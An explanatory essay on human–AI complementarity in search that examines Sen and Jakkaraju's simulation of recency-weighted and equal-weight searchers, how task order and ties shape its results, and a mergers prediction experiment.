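# Complementarity between human and AI problem-solvers: rule-based and heuristic search in joint decisions

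## What it means for people and machines to complement each other in a search

Human–AI complementarity is the idea that a person and an AI system working on the same problem can do better together than separately. Researchers in economics, management and computer science use the term, though not always for the same thing. The practical question is whether the person adds something to what the machine finds or the machine makes the person unnecessary. It comes up wherever both could plausibly do the work, such as when a doctor and a program read the same scan, or an engineer and a coding agent work on the same bug.

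Many accounts of complementarity start with what each side is good at, such as human judgement or machine speed. *When Should AI Follow?* (Sen and Jakkaraju, 2025) starts with how each side searches. In its simulation, the person relies on the latest experience, the machine weighs a stretch of past experience evenly, and much depends on who goes first. Understanding or disputing this argument requires some ideas from early research on problem-solving and from economics.

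### Search and heuristics

Search here means looking for a good solution, either by generating candidates and judging them or by settling a series of choices one at a time. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958), in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, described problem-solving as a search through "a very large space of possible solutions", where the space is the set of all candidates. Someone who has forgotten a four-digit code can try all 10,000 candidates. For chess, Csaszar and Steinberger, in *Organizations as Artificial Intelligences*, cite an estimate of 10⁴⁶ positions reachable from the opening, of which even a very fast computer can examine only a tiny fraction.

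A searcher has to skip most of a space like that. A heuristic is a shortcut for doing so that uses only part of the available information and does not guarantee the best answer. A chess program may score a position by the value of the remaining pieces and the safety of the king, then choose a move that leads towards high-scoring positions. Except near the end of a game, it cannot establish that the move wins.

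Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of artificial intelligence, put heuristics at the centre of the field in a speech to operations researchers in November 1957. The printed version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), appears at length in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). They called a problem well-structured if one can state it explicitly in numbers and solve it by a known, feasible calculation. Most executive decisions don't fit that description. A sick-leave policy consists of words, for example, and nobody has a formula for the quality of a school system. They added that most practical problems have no workable algorithm. Managers handled such problems by "judgment and intuition". Simon and Newell claimed that a theory of heuristic search could explain how people do this and let a computer do it too.

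Newell, Shaw and Simon's best evidence was the Logic Theorist, a program that looked for proofs in elementary logic. They gave it the first 52 theorems from a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, and it proved 38 of them, about half of those in under a minute each. It worked backwards from the statement it had to prove and tried substitutions only in known theorems that resembled that statement, about a tenth of its list. The researchers estimated that the main exhaustive method they had devised would have needed hundreds or even thousands of years for proofs that the program found in minutes. However, the program was not guaranteed to find a proof, and it failed on the other 14 theorems. The results were strong evidence about machines, since the proofs could be read, but weaker evidence about people, because the researchers had not fitted the program to human data and compared the two only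 in broad outline.

The terms "heuristic" and "rule-based" therefore do not separate people from machines. The early dispute was between two ways of programming a computer. Gigerenzer and Goldstein's *Herbert Simon on mind as computer* quotes a letter in which Simon recalled that John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two other pioneers, had taken formal logic as their model and "had no glimpse of heuristic search". A heuristic is itself a rule, and a program can follow it exactly. People are in the same position as the chess program. Csaszar and Steinberger trace the link to Simon's idea of bounded rationality, which holds that a person can take only so much into account and so settles for a solution that is good enough. Any theory that assigns heuristic search to the person and rule-based search to the machine must therefore specify which heuristic and which rule.

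Newell and Simon (1976) later tied intelligence to the order of search, saying that it consists in "making wise choices of what to do next". A system with limited resources generates possible solutions one after another until one passes the test, and it is intelligent to the extent that it arranges for real solutions to turn up early.

### A landscape with a false summit

When choices interact, a searcher can't easily judge what to do next. Researchers usually study this problem with the NK model, which the biologist Stuart Kauffman developed for evolution and Daniel Levinthal later applied to organisations. In the model, a searcher faces N yes-or-no choices. The contribution of each choice depends on its own setting and on the settings of K others, and the value of a complete combination is the average of the N contributions. *Human search in a fitness landscape* (Vuculescu, Pedersen and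 colleagues, 2019) gives the example of designing an educational app made of interconnected modules, where changing one module can affect how another works.

They also give a numerical example with N = 3 and K = 1. The first choice's contribution depends on the first and second choices, the second's on the second and third, and the third's on the third and first. For yes–yes–no the three contributions are 0.75, 0.42 and 0.95, which average 0.71. Vuculescu and colleagues print one of the other contributions as 66, evidently a slip for 0.66. With that correction, the eight possible combinations have these values:

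| First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Value | Best single change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 0.53 | to yes–no–no (0.92) |
| No | No | Yes | 0.27 | to no–yes–yes (0.74) |
| No | Yes | No | 0.62 | to no–yes–yes (0.74) |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.74 | none improves: local peak |
| Yes | No | No | 0.92 | none improves: best of all |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.39 | to yes–no–no (0.92) |
| Yes | Yes | No | 0.71 | to yes–no–no (0.92) |
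| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.57 | to no–yes–yes (0.74) |

A searcher who changes one choice at a time, always making the best change available and stopping when none helps, reaches the best combination in one step from no–no–no. From no–no–yes, the same searcher climbs to no–yes–yes, worth 0.74, and stops there because the three combinations one change away are worth 0.62, 0.57 and 0.27. No–yes–yes is a local peak, meaning that it is better than every combination one change away but is not the best overall. The searcher ends there from half of the eight starting points.

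The searcher gets trapped because the choices interact. At no–yes–yes, switching the first choice to yes raises its own contribution from 0.64 to 0.75 but lowers the third choice's from 0.66 to 0.04. If K were zero, each choice would have one best setting regardless of the others, and changing one choice at a time would always reach the best combination. Here the best combination differs from the local peak in all three choices, so even a searcher who could change two at once would find nothing better than 0.71 and would stay there.

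Modellers often treat the ratio of K to N as a measure of how hard a problem is. Vuculescu and colleagues object that difficulty depends also on how the searcher moves, and on features the ratio misses, such as slopes that lead away from the best solution or flat stretches that give no guidance. Their objection matters for pairs of searchers. If a second searcher takes over at no–yes–yes and also changes one thing at a time, the second adds nothing. A second searcher who ignores the first and starts afresh from no–no–no finds the 0.92 at once. Whether a partner is any use depends on how the partner searches and on where the partner starts. (Sen and Jakkaraju borrow the letters N and K for a different model, in which K counts the earlier choices that influence the next one and the payoffs contain no local peaks.)

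### Side by side or in turn

In a modular task, the person and the machine do separate parts and then pool the results. For example, someone looking for a flat might phone agents about the north of the city while a program scans the listings for the south. Neither search affects the other, and the two sets of results are combined at the end of the week.

In a sequenced task, the second searcher starts from what the first produced. Writing a letter of application is machine-first if a program drafts the letter and the applicant revises it, and human-first if the roles are reversed. Either way, the reviser inherits the draft's structure and mistakes, and may never consider a letter organized differently.

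The Logic Theorist is an early and fairly clear example of how much a search can depend on the earlier results it starts with. With all the earlier theorems of the chapter in memory, the program proved Theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds. When Newell and colleagues removed those theorems and left only the axioms, it failed. With the axioms and one helpful theorem, it succeeded in fifteen minutes. Extra theorems could also slow the program down. Theorem 2.48 took about 45 minutes with every earlier theorem available, because the program explored so many dead ends, and about 15 minutes with only the axioms and one earlier theorem. These are runs of one program on a handful of logic problems, so they cannot settle whether a person or a machine should go first. But they give a reason to expect that the order will matter, because what one searcher hands over can shorten the other's search or send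 it down the wrong path.

### What counts as a gain

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, distinguish two standards for judging a person and a machine working together. Augmentation means that the person does better with the machine than alone. Synergy, the harder standard to meet, means that the pair does better than either the person or the machine alone.

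An experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, which Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, shows that people helped by a machine can do better than people alone and still do worse than the machine alone. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% of the time when they saw the machine's predictions. The machine alone was right 73% of the time, so leaving the people out would have given more accurate answers. The researchers used the same design for classifying images of birds, again with a machine that was 73% accurate. People scored 81% alone and 90% with the machine, which is synergy because the combination did better than either one alone.

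Augmentation, where the pair outperforms the person alone, is the sensible standard when law, ethics or safety rules out leaving the decision to a machine. If a doctor must sign every diagnosis, for example, the hospital needs to know whether the program improves the doctor's diagnoses. When the machine could do the job alone, performance justifies keeping the person involved only if there is synergy, meaning that the pair outperforms both the person and the machine working alone. On average, the pairs in the 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled showed augmentation but not synergy.

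Economists call two inputs complements if having one raises what the other adds, and substitutes if having one lowers it. Applying this to a person and a machine requires the score V for each alone, for both together, and for neither. The two are complements if V(both) − V(machine) is larger than V(person) − V(neither), and substitutes if it is smaller.

Suppose the score on a task is 0 with neither the person nor the machine, 60 with the person alone, 90 with the machine alone and 95 with both. There is synergy, because the pair scores higher than either does alone. But the person adds 60 points without the machine and only 5 with it, so economists would call the two substitutes. If the pair scored 85 instead, there would be augmentation without synergy, and adding the person would lower the machine's score by 5 points. The bird experiment most likely resembles the first case. The person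 added 17 points to the machine's score, so the two were complements only if guessing would have classified more than 64% of the birds correctly.

This is partly arithmetic, because on a scale that stops at 100, a machine that scores 90 leaves room for at most 10 more points, however good the person is. Two searchers who each do well alone will almost always look like substitutes on such a scale. Complements appear where each is weak without the other. For example, a chemist who reads no Japanese might score 10 on questions about a Japanese chemistry paper, and a translation program with little grasp of chemistry might score 20, while the two together score 70. If the score is 0 when neither takes part, the chemist adds 10 points without the program and 50 with it. As long as neither party does harm when working alone, complements in the economists' sense always show synergy, because the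 pair must beat the better single score by more than the weaker party adds alone. A pair can also show synergy without being complements, as the pair with 95 shows.

Studies of human–AI teams are likely to miss the strongest cases of complementarity, which are tasks that the person, the machine or both cannot perform alone. Vaccaro and colleagues included only experiments that reported scores for the person alone, the machine alone and the two together, and they note that this excludes such tasks.

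These literatures use "complementarity" in different senses. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, define it as a team making less error than either member alone. Vaccaro and colleagues call this synergy, and a team can achieve it even when its members are substitutes. Ferrario and colleagues also point out that a yes-or-no test ignores the size of the gain and the effort behind it. A pair passes whether it gains a tenth of a point or twenty points, and whether the gain takes a glance or an hour of careful checking. A poor performer and a slightly worse one can pass by being "less bad together". Someone deciding whether to pay a person to sit beside the machine that scores 90 would need to weigh the 5 extra points against the cost of that person's work.

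### The mixed-pair test

Simulations can also compare a mixed pair, one simulated person and one simulated machine, with two simulated people and with two simulated machines, which experiments with people seldom do. Sen and Jakkaraju count the mixed pair as complementary if it outperforms both of the other pairs on the same task. They call this definition "deliberately conservative", meaning that calling a pair complementary claims little, and it is a weaker test than synergy.

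On a modular task with two halves, a person might score 80 on the first half and 40 on the second, while a machine scores 50 and 90. In Sen and Jakkaraju's model, the joint payoff is the average of the two members' scores. Two people then get 60, two machines get 70, and a person on the first half with a machine on the second gets 85, so the mixed pair does best. But the person would have scored 80 and the machine 90 whoever did the other half. Neither improved the other's work, and the whole gain comes from how the halves were assigned. The pair's 85 is also below the machine's own 90, because an average never exceeds the larger of two scores. The measure can therefore rank ways of dividing and ordering the work, but it can't show a pair outdoing its better member, a limit Sen and Jakkaraju acknowledge.

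## The model of rule-based machine search and heuristic human search

In the simulation by Sen and Jakkaraju, each searcher makes a series of yes-or-no choices in order, where 1 is a good choice and 0 is a bad one. To make the next choice, a searcher averages some of the earlier ones. If the average is 0.5 or more, the next choice is 1, and otherwise it is 0. Runs of good or bad choices therefore tend to continue. The simulated person and the simulated machine differ in how they take the average and in how many choices they have to make.

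### Two ways of averaging the past

The machine follows the equal-weight rule, which Sen and Jakkaraju called "rule-based" search in 2025. It averages the last K choices, and each counts the same:

average = (oldest + … + newest) ÷ K

The person follows the recency-weighted rule, which they called "heuristic" search. The oldest of the last K choices counts once, the next oldest counts twice, and so on up to the newest, which counts K times:

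average = (1 × oldest + 2 × next oldest + … + K × newest) ÷ (1 + 2 + … + K)

(Taken literally, the indices in the 2025 formula would give the most weight to the oldest choice. The text and the worked examples leave no doubt that the newest should count most.)

In an example from the latest version of the paper, both searchers have the same history, 1, 1, 0, 0, from oldest to newest, and K is 4. The person's average is (1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0 + 4 × 0) ÷ 10, or 0.30, so the next choice is 0. The machine's average is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.50, and a tie counts as a pass, so the next choice is 1. The choices differ because the person gives more weight to the two recent failures, while the machine weights all four results equally.

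Working through a few more steps by hand shows that this one difference leaves two searchers with the same past permanently at opposite extremes. The person's last four choices are now 1, 0, 0, 0, which average 0.10. The next choice is another 0, which pushes the last success out of the window, and every later choice is 0. The machine's window becomes 1, 0, 0, 1, then 0, 0, 1, 1, then 0, 1, 1, 1, and every later choice is 1. Sen and Jakkaraju call these end states "absorbing regimes", and most of their results come from them.

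The person's rule sometimes does better than the machine's. In the 2025 version's example, the history is 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and K is 5, so the person's weighted average is 9 ÷ 15, or 0.6, and the machine's average is 2 ÷ 5, or 0.4. If both carry on from there, the person makes only good choices and the machine makes only bad ones. Recency weighting responds quickly to the latest results, which helps after a recent improvement and hurts after a recent slump.

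The simulation also includes the coin-flip rule, which ignores the past and makes each choice at random. It is right half the time on average, and it cannot get stuck at either extreme.

### What one searcher hands to the other

Three numbers define a task. N is the length of a searcher's row of choices. The machine's N is always larger than the person's, because Sen and Jakkaraju assume that machines can process far longer sequences than human working memory allows. K is the number of past choices that go into the average. C is the number of choices the second searcher inherits from the first. When C is zero, the task is modular and each searcher starts from a random draw.

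A searcher's payoff is the share of 1s in the row. Sen and Jakkaraju average this payoff over 1,000 runs for each combination of settings. The joint payoff weights the person's share and the machine's share equally, so a person's ten choices count as much in total as a machine's fifty.

The latest version works through a human-first task step by step. The person has settled six choices as 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1. The machine inherits all six, averages four at a time, and has eight choices of its own to settle:

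| Machine's choice | The four choices it averages | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1, 0, 0, 1 from the person | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2nd | 0, 0, 1, 0 from the person | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3rd | 0, 1, 0, 1 from the person | 0.50 | 1 |
| 4th | 1, 0, 1 from the person; 1 of its own | 0.75 | 1 |
| 5th | 0, 1 from the person; 1, 0 of its own | 0.50 | 1 |
| 6th | 1 from the person; 1, 0, 1 of its own | 0.75 | 1 |
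| 7th | 1, 1, 1, 1 of its own | 1.00 | 1 |
| 8th | 1, 1, 1, 1 of its own | 1.00 | 1 |

The person got three choices out of six right and the machine seven out of eight, for a joint payoff of about 0.69. By the seventh choice, none of the person's work is left in the window, an effect Sen and Jakkaraju call memory fading. The person still influences the result, because their work started the run of 1s that the machine now extends indefinitely. If the machine had switched to the coin-flip rule, it would have made the first six choices the same way and the last two at random.

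In a machine-first task, the simulated person starts from the machine's first C choices and continues with the recency-weighted rule. The person does not look through the machine's output for the best parts, unlike the manager in the usual picture, who picks from a machine's list of options.

### When the two work separately

In modular tasks, Sen and Jakkaraju found the highest joint payoff when the machine's task was about five times as long as the person's. The payoff was lower when the two tasks were similar in length or when the machine's was much more than five times as long. The best results also required the person to look back over fewer than half as many choices as the machine did. Sen and Jakkaraju interpreted a larger K as greater sophistication in the person, so they advised people who work apart from a machine to avoid overcomplicating their search.

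Experts, defined as people whose K was more than three times the machine's, were an exception. Pairs with an expert did well when the machine's task was very short or very long, although they never reached the payoff of the best pairs with a less sophisticated person. Based on these results, the 2025 version recommended that firms whose work splits cleanly into separate parts prioritize sophisticated AI over human capital, but added that such work is rare.

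The five-to-one ratio is less firm than it sounds, because it comes from smoothed curves and the best length evidently depends on the other settings. Another draft contains a table of 49 average payoffs for modular tasks, sorted into sevenths by the relative length of the machine's task and by what the draft calls task complexity. In the fourth complexity group, the payoff rises from 0.379 to 0.470 as the machine's task lengthens and then drops to 0.406, which fits the reported pattern. In the sixth group, it falls throughout, from 0.467 to 0.411, so the shortest machine tasks have the highest payoff.

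All 49 averages are also below 0.5, the average two searchers would score by flipping a coin for every choice, and the highest is 0.476. The modular peak is therefore the best of a rather poor set of arrangements, and there is little reason to expect a good outcome from copying it.

### When the machine goes first

In the 2025 version, machine-first tasks follow a similar curve, and joint payoffs are highest when the machine's task is about five times as long as the person's. The new element is C. The gains shrink once the person inherits more than half as many choices as the machine averages at a time. They shrink fastest when the person inherits more than twice as many and the machine's task is very long. For example, if the machine averages its last eight choices, the person should inherit fewer than four and certainly not more than sixteen.

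Sen and Jakkaraju attribute this to the person's rule. Recency weighting is a useful local correction when there is little to absorb, but it becomes a bias when the person has to build on a long inheritance. The averages in the other draft support the direction of this result, though they seem to show a sharp drop rather than a gradual decline. Where the inheritance is largest relative to the person's own K, the joint payoff is about 0.2 however long the machine's task is. In the remaining groups it is between roughly 0.33 and 0.50, with no steady rise as the inheritance gets smaller.

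In this order, when the machine's task is four to six times as long as the person's, the machine also generates over 3.5 times as many interim solutions as the person goes on to use. The 2025 version called this "AI wastage" and attributed it to the person's limited attention. But some surplus follows from the set-up, because a machine with five times as many choices to settle produces far more material than a person with a short row could use, and producing it takes no resources in the model. The figure would matter more if machine search took substantial resources or if reading through the surplus took up the person's time.

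### When the person goes first

The highest joint payoffs in the simulation come from human-first tasks in which the person has done well. With the equal-weight rule, the machine then preserves the good start and extends it over a much longer row. Sen and Jakkaraju report an average joint payoff of 0.68 in 2025 and 0.66 in another draft when the person succeeds, compared with a maximum of 0.43 for machine-first tasks. The 0.43 is the peak of a smoothed curve, and the table of machine-first averages in the same draft goes up to 0.501, which is still well below the human-first averages. The human-first averages, however, include only runs in which the person succeeded.

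After an unsuccessful person the ranking of the machine's rules reverses, and the coin-flip rule does slightly better than the equal-weight rule. An extreme case makes the reason clear. Suppose a person settles six choices, and a machine inherits them and settles sixty more:

| | Equal-weight machine | Coin-flip machine |
|---|---|---|
| Person got all six right | 60 of 60 right; joint payoff 1.00 | about 33 of 60 right; joint payoff about 0.78 |
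| Person got all six wrong | 0 of 60 right; joint payoff 0 | about 27 of 60 right; joint payoff about 0.23 |

The equal-weight machine repeats whatever it inherits, so a bad start carries through all its later choices. The coin-flip machine follows the person's lead for its first six choices and then gets about half of the other 54 right, whatever the person did. This explains why the coin-flip rule's performance fell sharply after a successful person when the machine's task was more than fifteen times as long, since a good start matters less in a longer task. In the simulation, the coin-flip rule had only a marginal advantage after an unsuccessful person, much smaller than in the extreme case. The coin-flip machine raises the pair's payoff only from very low to mediocre, although Sen and Jakkaraju describe it as rescuing the weak human.

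Of three arrangements, they rank an expert followed by an equal-weight machine first, a machine followed by an expert second, and a novice followed by a coin-flip machine last. The latest version adds an experiment on predicting the returns to company mergers, which they say reproduces this order. They present the ranking as a challenge to what they see as the usual practice, in which a machine produces a broad set of options and a person then selects and refines them.

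The 2025 version illustrated the ranking with prompts for a language model. An expert who asks for a particular regression of price on demand, naming the lagged variable and the fixed effects, gets better output than someone who asks the model to analyse the data and then picks from the results. The illustration is plausible, but it doesn't separate the two orders very well, because in both cases the person writes first and the model responds. The expert has settled more of the problem before handing it over, which may reflect knowledge more than order.

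### From kinds of searcher to kinds of memory

The 2025 version presented this as a contrast between heuristic people and rule-based machines. In the latest version, Sen and Jakkaraju call that framing "untenable", since both rules are heuristics. They also don't think it would help to portray the machine as a reasoner without limits, because real AI systems have limits and are often expert at one task and mediocre at a closely related one. In the model, an all-knowing machine would also behave just like a human expert, so it would yield no distinctive theory.

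They now describe the two rules as different kinds of memory. They cite behavioural research in which people lean on recent and striking results, and argue that people do so more heavily as a task gets longer and more entangled. They claim only that an algorithm applies its procedure in the same way however long the task is. They use equal weighting as the simplest way to represent this consistency, and say that present AI systems do not update by taking equal-weight averages. In an earlier draft, they also tried the labels "satisficing" (settling for what is good enough) and "optimizing" for the same two calculations.

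The new account is more careful, but the feature it relies on most is missing from the person's formula. If people drift towards recent information under load, the newest choices should gain weight as the task grows. In the recency-weighted rule, the weights depend only on K, so they stay the same on a longer task. A larger K hardly changes the balance either. The newer half of the window carries 70% of the weight when K is 4 and 73% when K is 10, and it can never reach 75%. Because the simulated person's memory stays the same, any deterioration on longer tasks has to come from the way earlier choices affect later ones.

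Sen and Jakkaraju concede that a sceptic could read the model as comparing searchers who are more and less biased towards recent events, whether they are people or machines. They say that the results on order and inheritance would still hold, which seems right. But on that reading the model is less specifically about people and machines. An accountant who weighs ten years of figures evenly would play the machine's part, and a trading program that reacts mainly to the last hour's prices would play the person's.

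Two other corrections change what the results mean. The 2025 version called the simulation an NK model and described searchers escaping from local peaks. The latest version says that it is not a true NK model, because the searchers settle their choices one after another and the payoff adds up the good ones. Changing any 0 to a 1 always raises the payoff, so searchers get stuck only because of their past choices. The latest version therefore uses the term "interim solutions" for the surplus machine solutions that the 2025 version counted as local peaks.

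The other correction concerns the coin-flip rule. In 2025 Sen and Jakkaraju called a machine that followed it "hallucinatory" and suggested that a firm short of skilled people might gain from investing in such an AI. They now call the rule "memoryless stochastic adaptation" and state that it does not model hallucination, which in current usage means confident, patterned error. For example, a language model may invent a court case that looks real. Coin flips have no such pattern, and in this model they are right half the time by construction. The simulation gives no evidence that confident errors would help, so it no longer supports the 2025 suggestion about hallucinating systems.

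### Fast and slow learning

Sen and Jakkaraju draw the idea behind the two kinds of memory from *Cautious Exploitation* (Levinthal and Schliesmann, 2025), which examines how quickly an organisation should revise its beliefs. They match the person's rule to fast learning, which responds quickly and is volatile, and the machine's rule to slow learning, which is stable and preserves history.

Levinthal and Schliesmann simulated an organisation that repeatedly chooses among options, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. Each option succeeds with a fixed probability that the organisation does not know. The organisation holds a belief between 0 and 1 about each option and revises it after trying that option. After a success the belief rises by a fraction φ of its distance from 1, and after a failure it falls by the same fraction of its distance from 0. From a belief of 0.5, a slow learner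 with φ at 0.1 moves to 0.55 after a success or 0.45 after a failure. The fastest learner, with φ at 1, moves to 1 or 0 after a single result.

With 100 options and 100 rounds, slow learning did best when the organisation always chose the option it currently believed in most. It earned about 21% less than an organisation that chose the best option every time, while the fastest learners earned about 32% less. The slow learner tried only seven or eight options, but once it found one in the top tenth, it almost never abandoned it after an unlucky failure, whereas faster learners often did. However, slow learning combined with a lot of random exploration produced the worst result of all, a loss of about 44%.

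The benefit also depended on noise. When Levinthal and Schliesmann made each option return its exact value every time, the speed of learning hardly mattered for an organisation that always chose the option it currently rated highest. Faster learning with moderate exploration then did best, because one try was enough to judge an option and the difficulty was finding a better one.

Even a slow learner gives recent results more weight than older ones. With φ at 0.1, the newest result has a weight of 0.1, the one before it 0.09, and the one ten steps before the newest about 0.035. Levinthal and Schliesmann treat the plain average of all past experience, which weights every result equally, as a separate rule. Under that rule, learning is fast at first, because the first result moves the belief halfway, and almost stops as results accumulate. In a version with ten options, the slow learner lost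 about 11%, against about 12% for plain averaging with the best amount of exploration.

The machine's equal-weight rule lies between the two. It averages only the last K choices, so it never stops responding to new ones. When K is 10, the newest choice always has a weight of 0.1, as it does for the slow learner, but the nine before it each have that weight too, and older choices have none.

The person's rule reliably gives faster learning only when both searchers look back over the same number of choices, K. The newest choice has a weight of 1/K under the machine's equal-weight rule and 2/(K + 1) under the person's recency-weighted rule, so with the same K the person learns up to twice as fast. But K varies between the searchers in the simulation, so the machine can be the faster learner. For example, a machine that averages its last two choices gives the newest a weight of 0.5, while a person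 who looks back over nine gives it 0.2.

Slow learning also helps for different reasons in the two models. In Levinthal and Schliesmann's model, it filters out luck, because a good option sometimes fails and an organisation that overreacts will drop it. Sen and Jakkaraju's model has no such luck, since each choice is simply good or bad and the next one follows from the average. Their slow learner does well after a successful person because it keeps copying a good start, and it would copy a bad start just as closely.

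## What the model's results rest on

The simulation's rules are short enough to work through by hand. The calculations below use only the two averaging formulas that Sen and Jakkaraju (2025) published in *Modeling AI-Human Collaboration as a Multi-Agent Adaptation*, so a reader can repeat each one. Much of what the model produces depends on how it treats ties and on which runs are included in the comparison.

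### The first computed choice repeats for ever

A searcher who starts from K choices computes the next one and then repeats it forever. Under the equal-weight rule, if at least half of the choices in the window are good (1s), the next choice is a 1. That 1 replaces the oldest choice in the window, so the number of 1s cannot fall, and every later choice is also a 1. If less than half are good, the next choice is a 0, the number of 1s cannot rise, and every later choice is also a 0.

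The recency-weighted rule has the same property. When the window moves on, every 1 already in it moves back one place and loses one unit of weight. There are at most K of them, so this lowers the weighted total by at most K. A new 1 adds K, which at least offsets that loss, while a new 0 adds nothing, so the total cannot rise.

A simulated machine with fifty choices to settle therefore makes one real decision and repeats it, so it searches very little. The exception is a second searcher that inherits more choices than it averages at a time, because its averaging window takes several steps to move through the inherited choices.

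### How ties decide the averages

Suppose that the random starting choices are fair and that a fair coin settles the next choice whenever the average is exactly 0.5. Swapping every 0 and 1 then leaves the model unchanged, because the starting choices are as likely as before, every window that led to a 1 now leads to a 0 and vice versa, and a fair coin still settles ties. The expected shares of good and bad choices must therefore be equal, so each is one half. This holds for a person or a machine, whether first or second, with any K and any length of row. Every arrangement would have an expected joint payoff of exactly one half, so no order or partner could beat another on average.

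Sen and Jakkaraju's formulas break this symmetry by counting an average of 0.5 as a pass. This causes an upward drift that differs between the two rules, although the latest version of their paper says it is the same for both. When K is 4, there are 16 possible starting windows. Under equal weights, the 6 windows with two 1s are ties. Under recency weights, a tie requires the weights of the 1s to add up to 5 out of 10, which happens only for 1, 0, 0, 1 and 0, 1, 1, 0. If ties count as passes, the machine ends in all 1s from 11 of the 16 windows and the person from 9. If ties count as failures, the figures are 5 and 7, and the person becomes the better searcher.

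The same count for other values of K gives these shares of starting windows that lead to an endless run of good choices:

| K | Machine, ties count as 1 | Person, ties count as 1 | Machine, ties count as 0 | Person, ties count as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 63% | 50% | 38% |
| 4 | 69% | 56% | 31% | 44% |
| 5 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 66% | 50% | 34% | 50% |
| 7 | 50% | 53% | 50% | 47% |
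| 8 | 64% | 53% | 36% | 47% |

When K is 3 and ties count as 1, the person is ahead, with 5 windows out of 8 against 4. Weights of 1, 2 and 3 can tie, but three equal weights cannot. When K is 5, neither rule can tie and the two are level. The ranking therefore reverses between a memory of three choices and one of four, then disappears at five, which would be hard to explain by how people or machines think.

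Ties matter just as much in the example that Sen and Jakkaraju use to explain inheritance. The person hands over 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, and the machine, averaging four values at a time, gets seven of its eight choices right. If ties count as 0, the machine's first three choices (averages 0.50, 0.25 and 0.50) are all 0. The fourth averages the person's last three values, 1, 0, 1, with the machine's own first 0, which is another tie and so another 0. The fifth and sixth average 0.25 and the last two average 0, so the machine gets all eight choices wrong and the joint payoff falls from 0.69 to 0.25.

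It is also unclear whether the program counted a tie, an average of exactly 0.5, as 1 or 0. The 2025 formula counts it as 1, but in the worked example printed with the formula, two ties lead to 0s. The reported results fit the example better. Turning a tie into a 1 can only raise later averages, so under the formula every average over all runs should be at least one half, give or take a hundredth or two for chance. Yet all 49 modular averages in the other draft are below one half, and so is the machine-first peak of 0.43. Counting ties as 0 would explain this, but so could an unfair starting draw or some other detail of the program, and only the code would show which explanation is right. If it is ties, the modular averages mostly reflect how often each rule produces one.

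The rules don't readily explain the five-to-one peak in modular tasks either. For a given K, a searcher's starting choices are right half the time on average, and all later choices have the same expected value, so a longer row only moves the searcher's average closer to that value. A peak would have to come from something else, such as the mix of row lengths and memories that make up each ratio, or the smoothing of the curves.

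### Comparing successful people with all machines

The highest payoff in the simulation, the human-first average of 0.68, leaves out the runs in which the person failed, so symmetry is not an argument against it. Sen and Jakkaraju count a person as high-performing if the person's own row paid off well. That row's payoff is half of the joint payoff, so selecting successful people raises the joint payoff before the machine contributes anything.

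For example, suppose a person makes ten choices and a machine makes fifty, all by independent coin flips. The joint payoff averages 0.50 over all runs. The person gets at least six right in 38% of runs. In those runs, the person averages 0.66 and the machine still averages 0.50, so the joint payoff is 0.58. In the runs where the person gets four or fewer right, it is 0.42. The "high performers" therefore score 0.16 higher than the "low performers", although neither group has any skill.

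Sen and Jakkaraju compared an average for human-first runs with a maximum for machine-first runs. This test is less severe than it sounds, because the average includes only runs in which the human had done well. They did not sort the machine-first runs by how well the machine had done, so the maximum is the best setting's average over all its runs.

The two rules can be compared directly when K is 4 and the second searcher inherits four choices. If three or four of those choices are good, both rules produce only 1s from then on. If one or none is good, both produce only 0s. The rules can differ only when exactly two are good, and these differences cancel out if a fair coin settles ties. A person who follows a successful machine therefore preserves its good start exactly as well as a machine that follows a successful person.

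A second person or machine following a first of the same kind would do equally well. This matters for the mixed-pair test because Sen and Jakkaraju concede that they have not yet run two people or two machines on sequenced tasks, where they report the strongest complementarity.

A real difference between the rules appears with longer memories. Suppose K is 5 and three of the five inherited choices are good, which can happen in ten ways. The machine continues with 1s in all ten cases and the person in eight. The person fails when the newest choice and one of the two before it are bad. If only two of the five are good, the machine continues with 0s in all ten cases, while the person recovers in two. The machine therefore follows a narrow majority more consistently than the person does, whether that majority is good or bad.

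Sen and Jakkaraju reply that amplification is the mechanism they intend to show, so it makes sense to look at what the machine does after good work. This is a fair defence of the claim about what follows a good start, but it does not establish that the person should go first, because whoever came second would amplify a machine's good start in much the same way.

The human-first order is preferable only if there is reason to expect the person to start better than the machine. In practice there may be, for example when an experienced lawyer knows which of a contract's clauses matter to the client. There is no such reason in the model, because every simulated person begins with a random draw and applies the same formula. At a given K, the high performers are the people who drew well.

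The model also gives a skilled person no way to help when working after the machine. Someone who sees that the machine's third choice was a mistake can neither correct it nor choose to ignore it. A senior editor revising a draft routinely does both. The simulation therefore could not have shown that a skilled person is valuable after a machine, even if that is true.

### The mergers experiment

In their mergers experiment, Sen and Jakkaraju tried to predict how much share prices would move around a deal's announcement, beyond what the wider market would explain. They fitted their statistical models to the 16,930 deals from 2008 to 2013 and tested them on the 16,930 from 2014 to 2020.

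In the expert-first arm, Sen and Jakkaraju took five characteristics of a deal from merger theory and built a model from every possible set of three, ten in all. They then used LASSO, a method that shrinks the weights of weak predictors and drops many of them, to select among each model's three characteristics and their three pairwise interactions. In the machine-first arm, LASSO started with all seven available variables and their 21 pairwise interactions. In the novice arm, nobody chose variables at the start or filtered them at the end. The benchmark was a naive forecast that every deal would earn the past average.

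| Arm | Size of the starting model | What reduces it | Error above the naive forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert first | 6 terms in each of ten models | LASSO, as the machine | 0.17% on average |
| Machine first | 28 terms | LASSO, as the person | 0.19% |
| Novice | 99 parameters | nothing | 0.28% |

The order matches the simulation's ranking. Nine of the ten expert-first models beat the machine-first model, three of them by a statistically significant margin, and all ten beat the novice model. Sen and Jakkaraju take this to show that informed judgement before a search is valuable, and that filtering afterwards recovers only part of that value.

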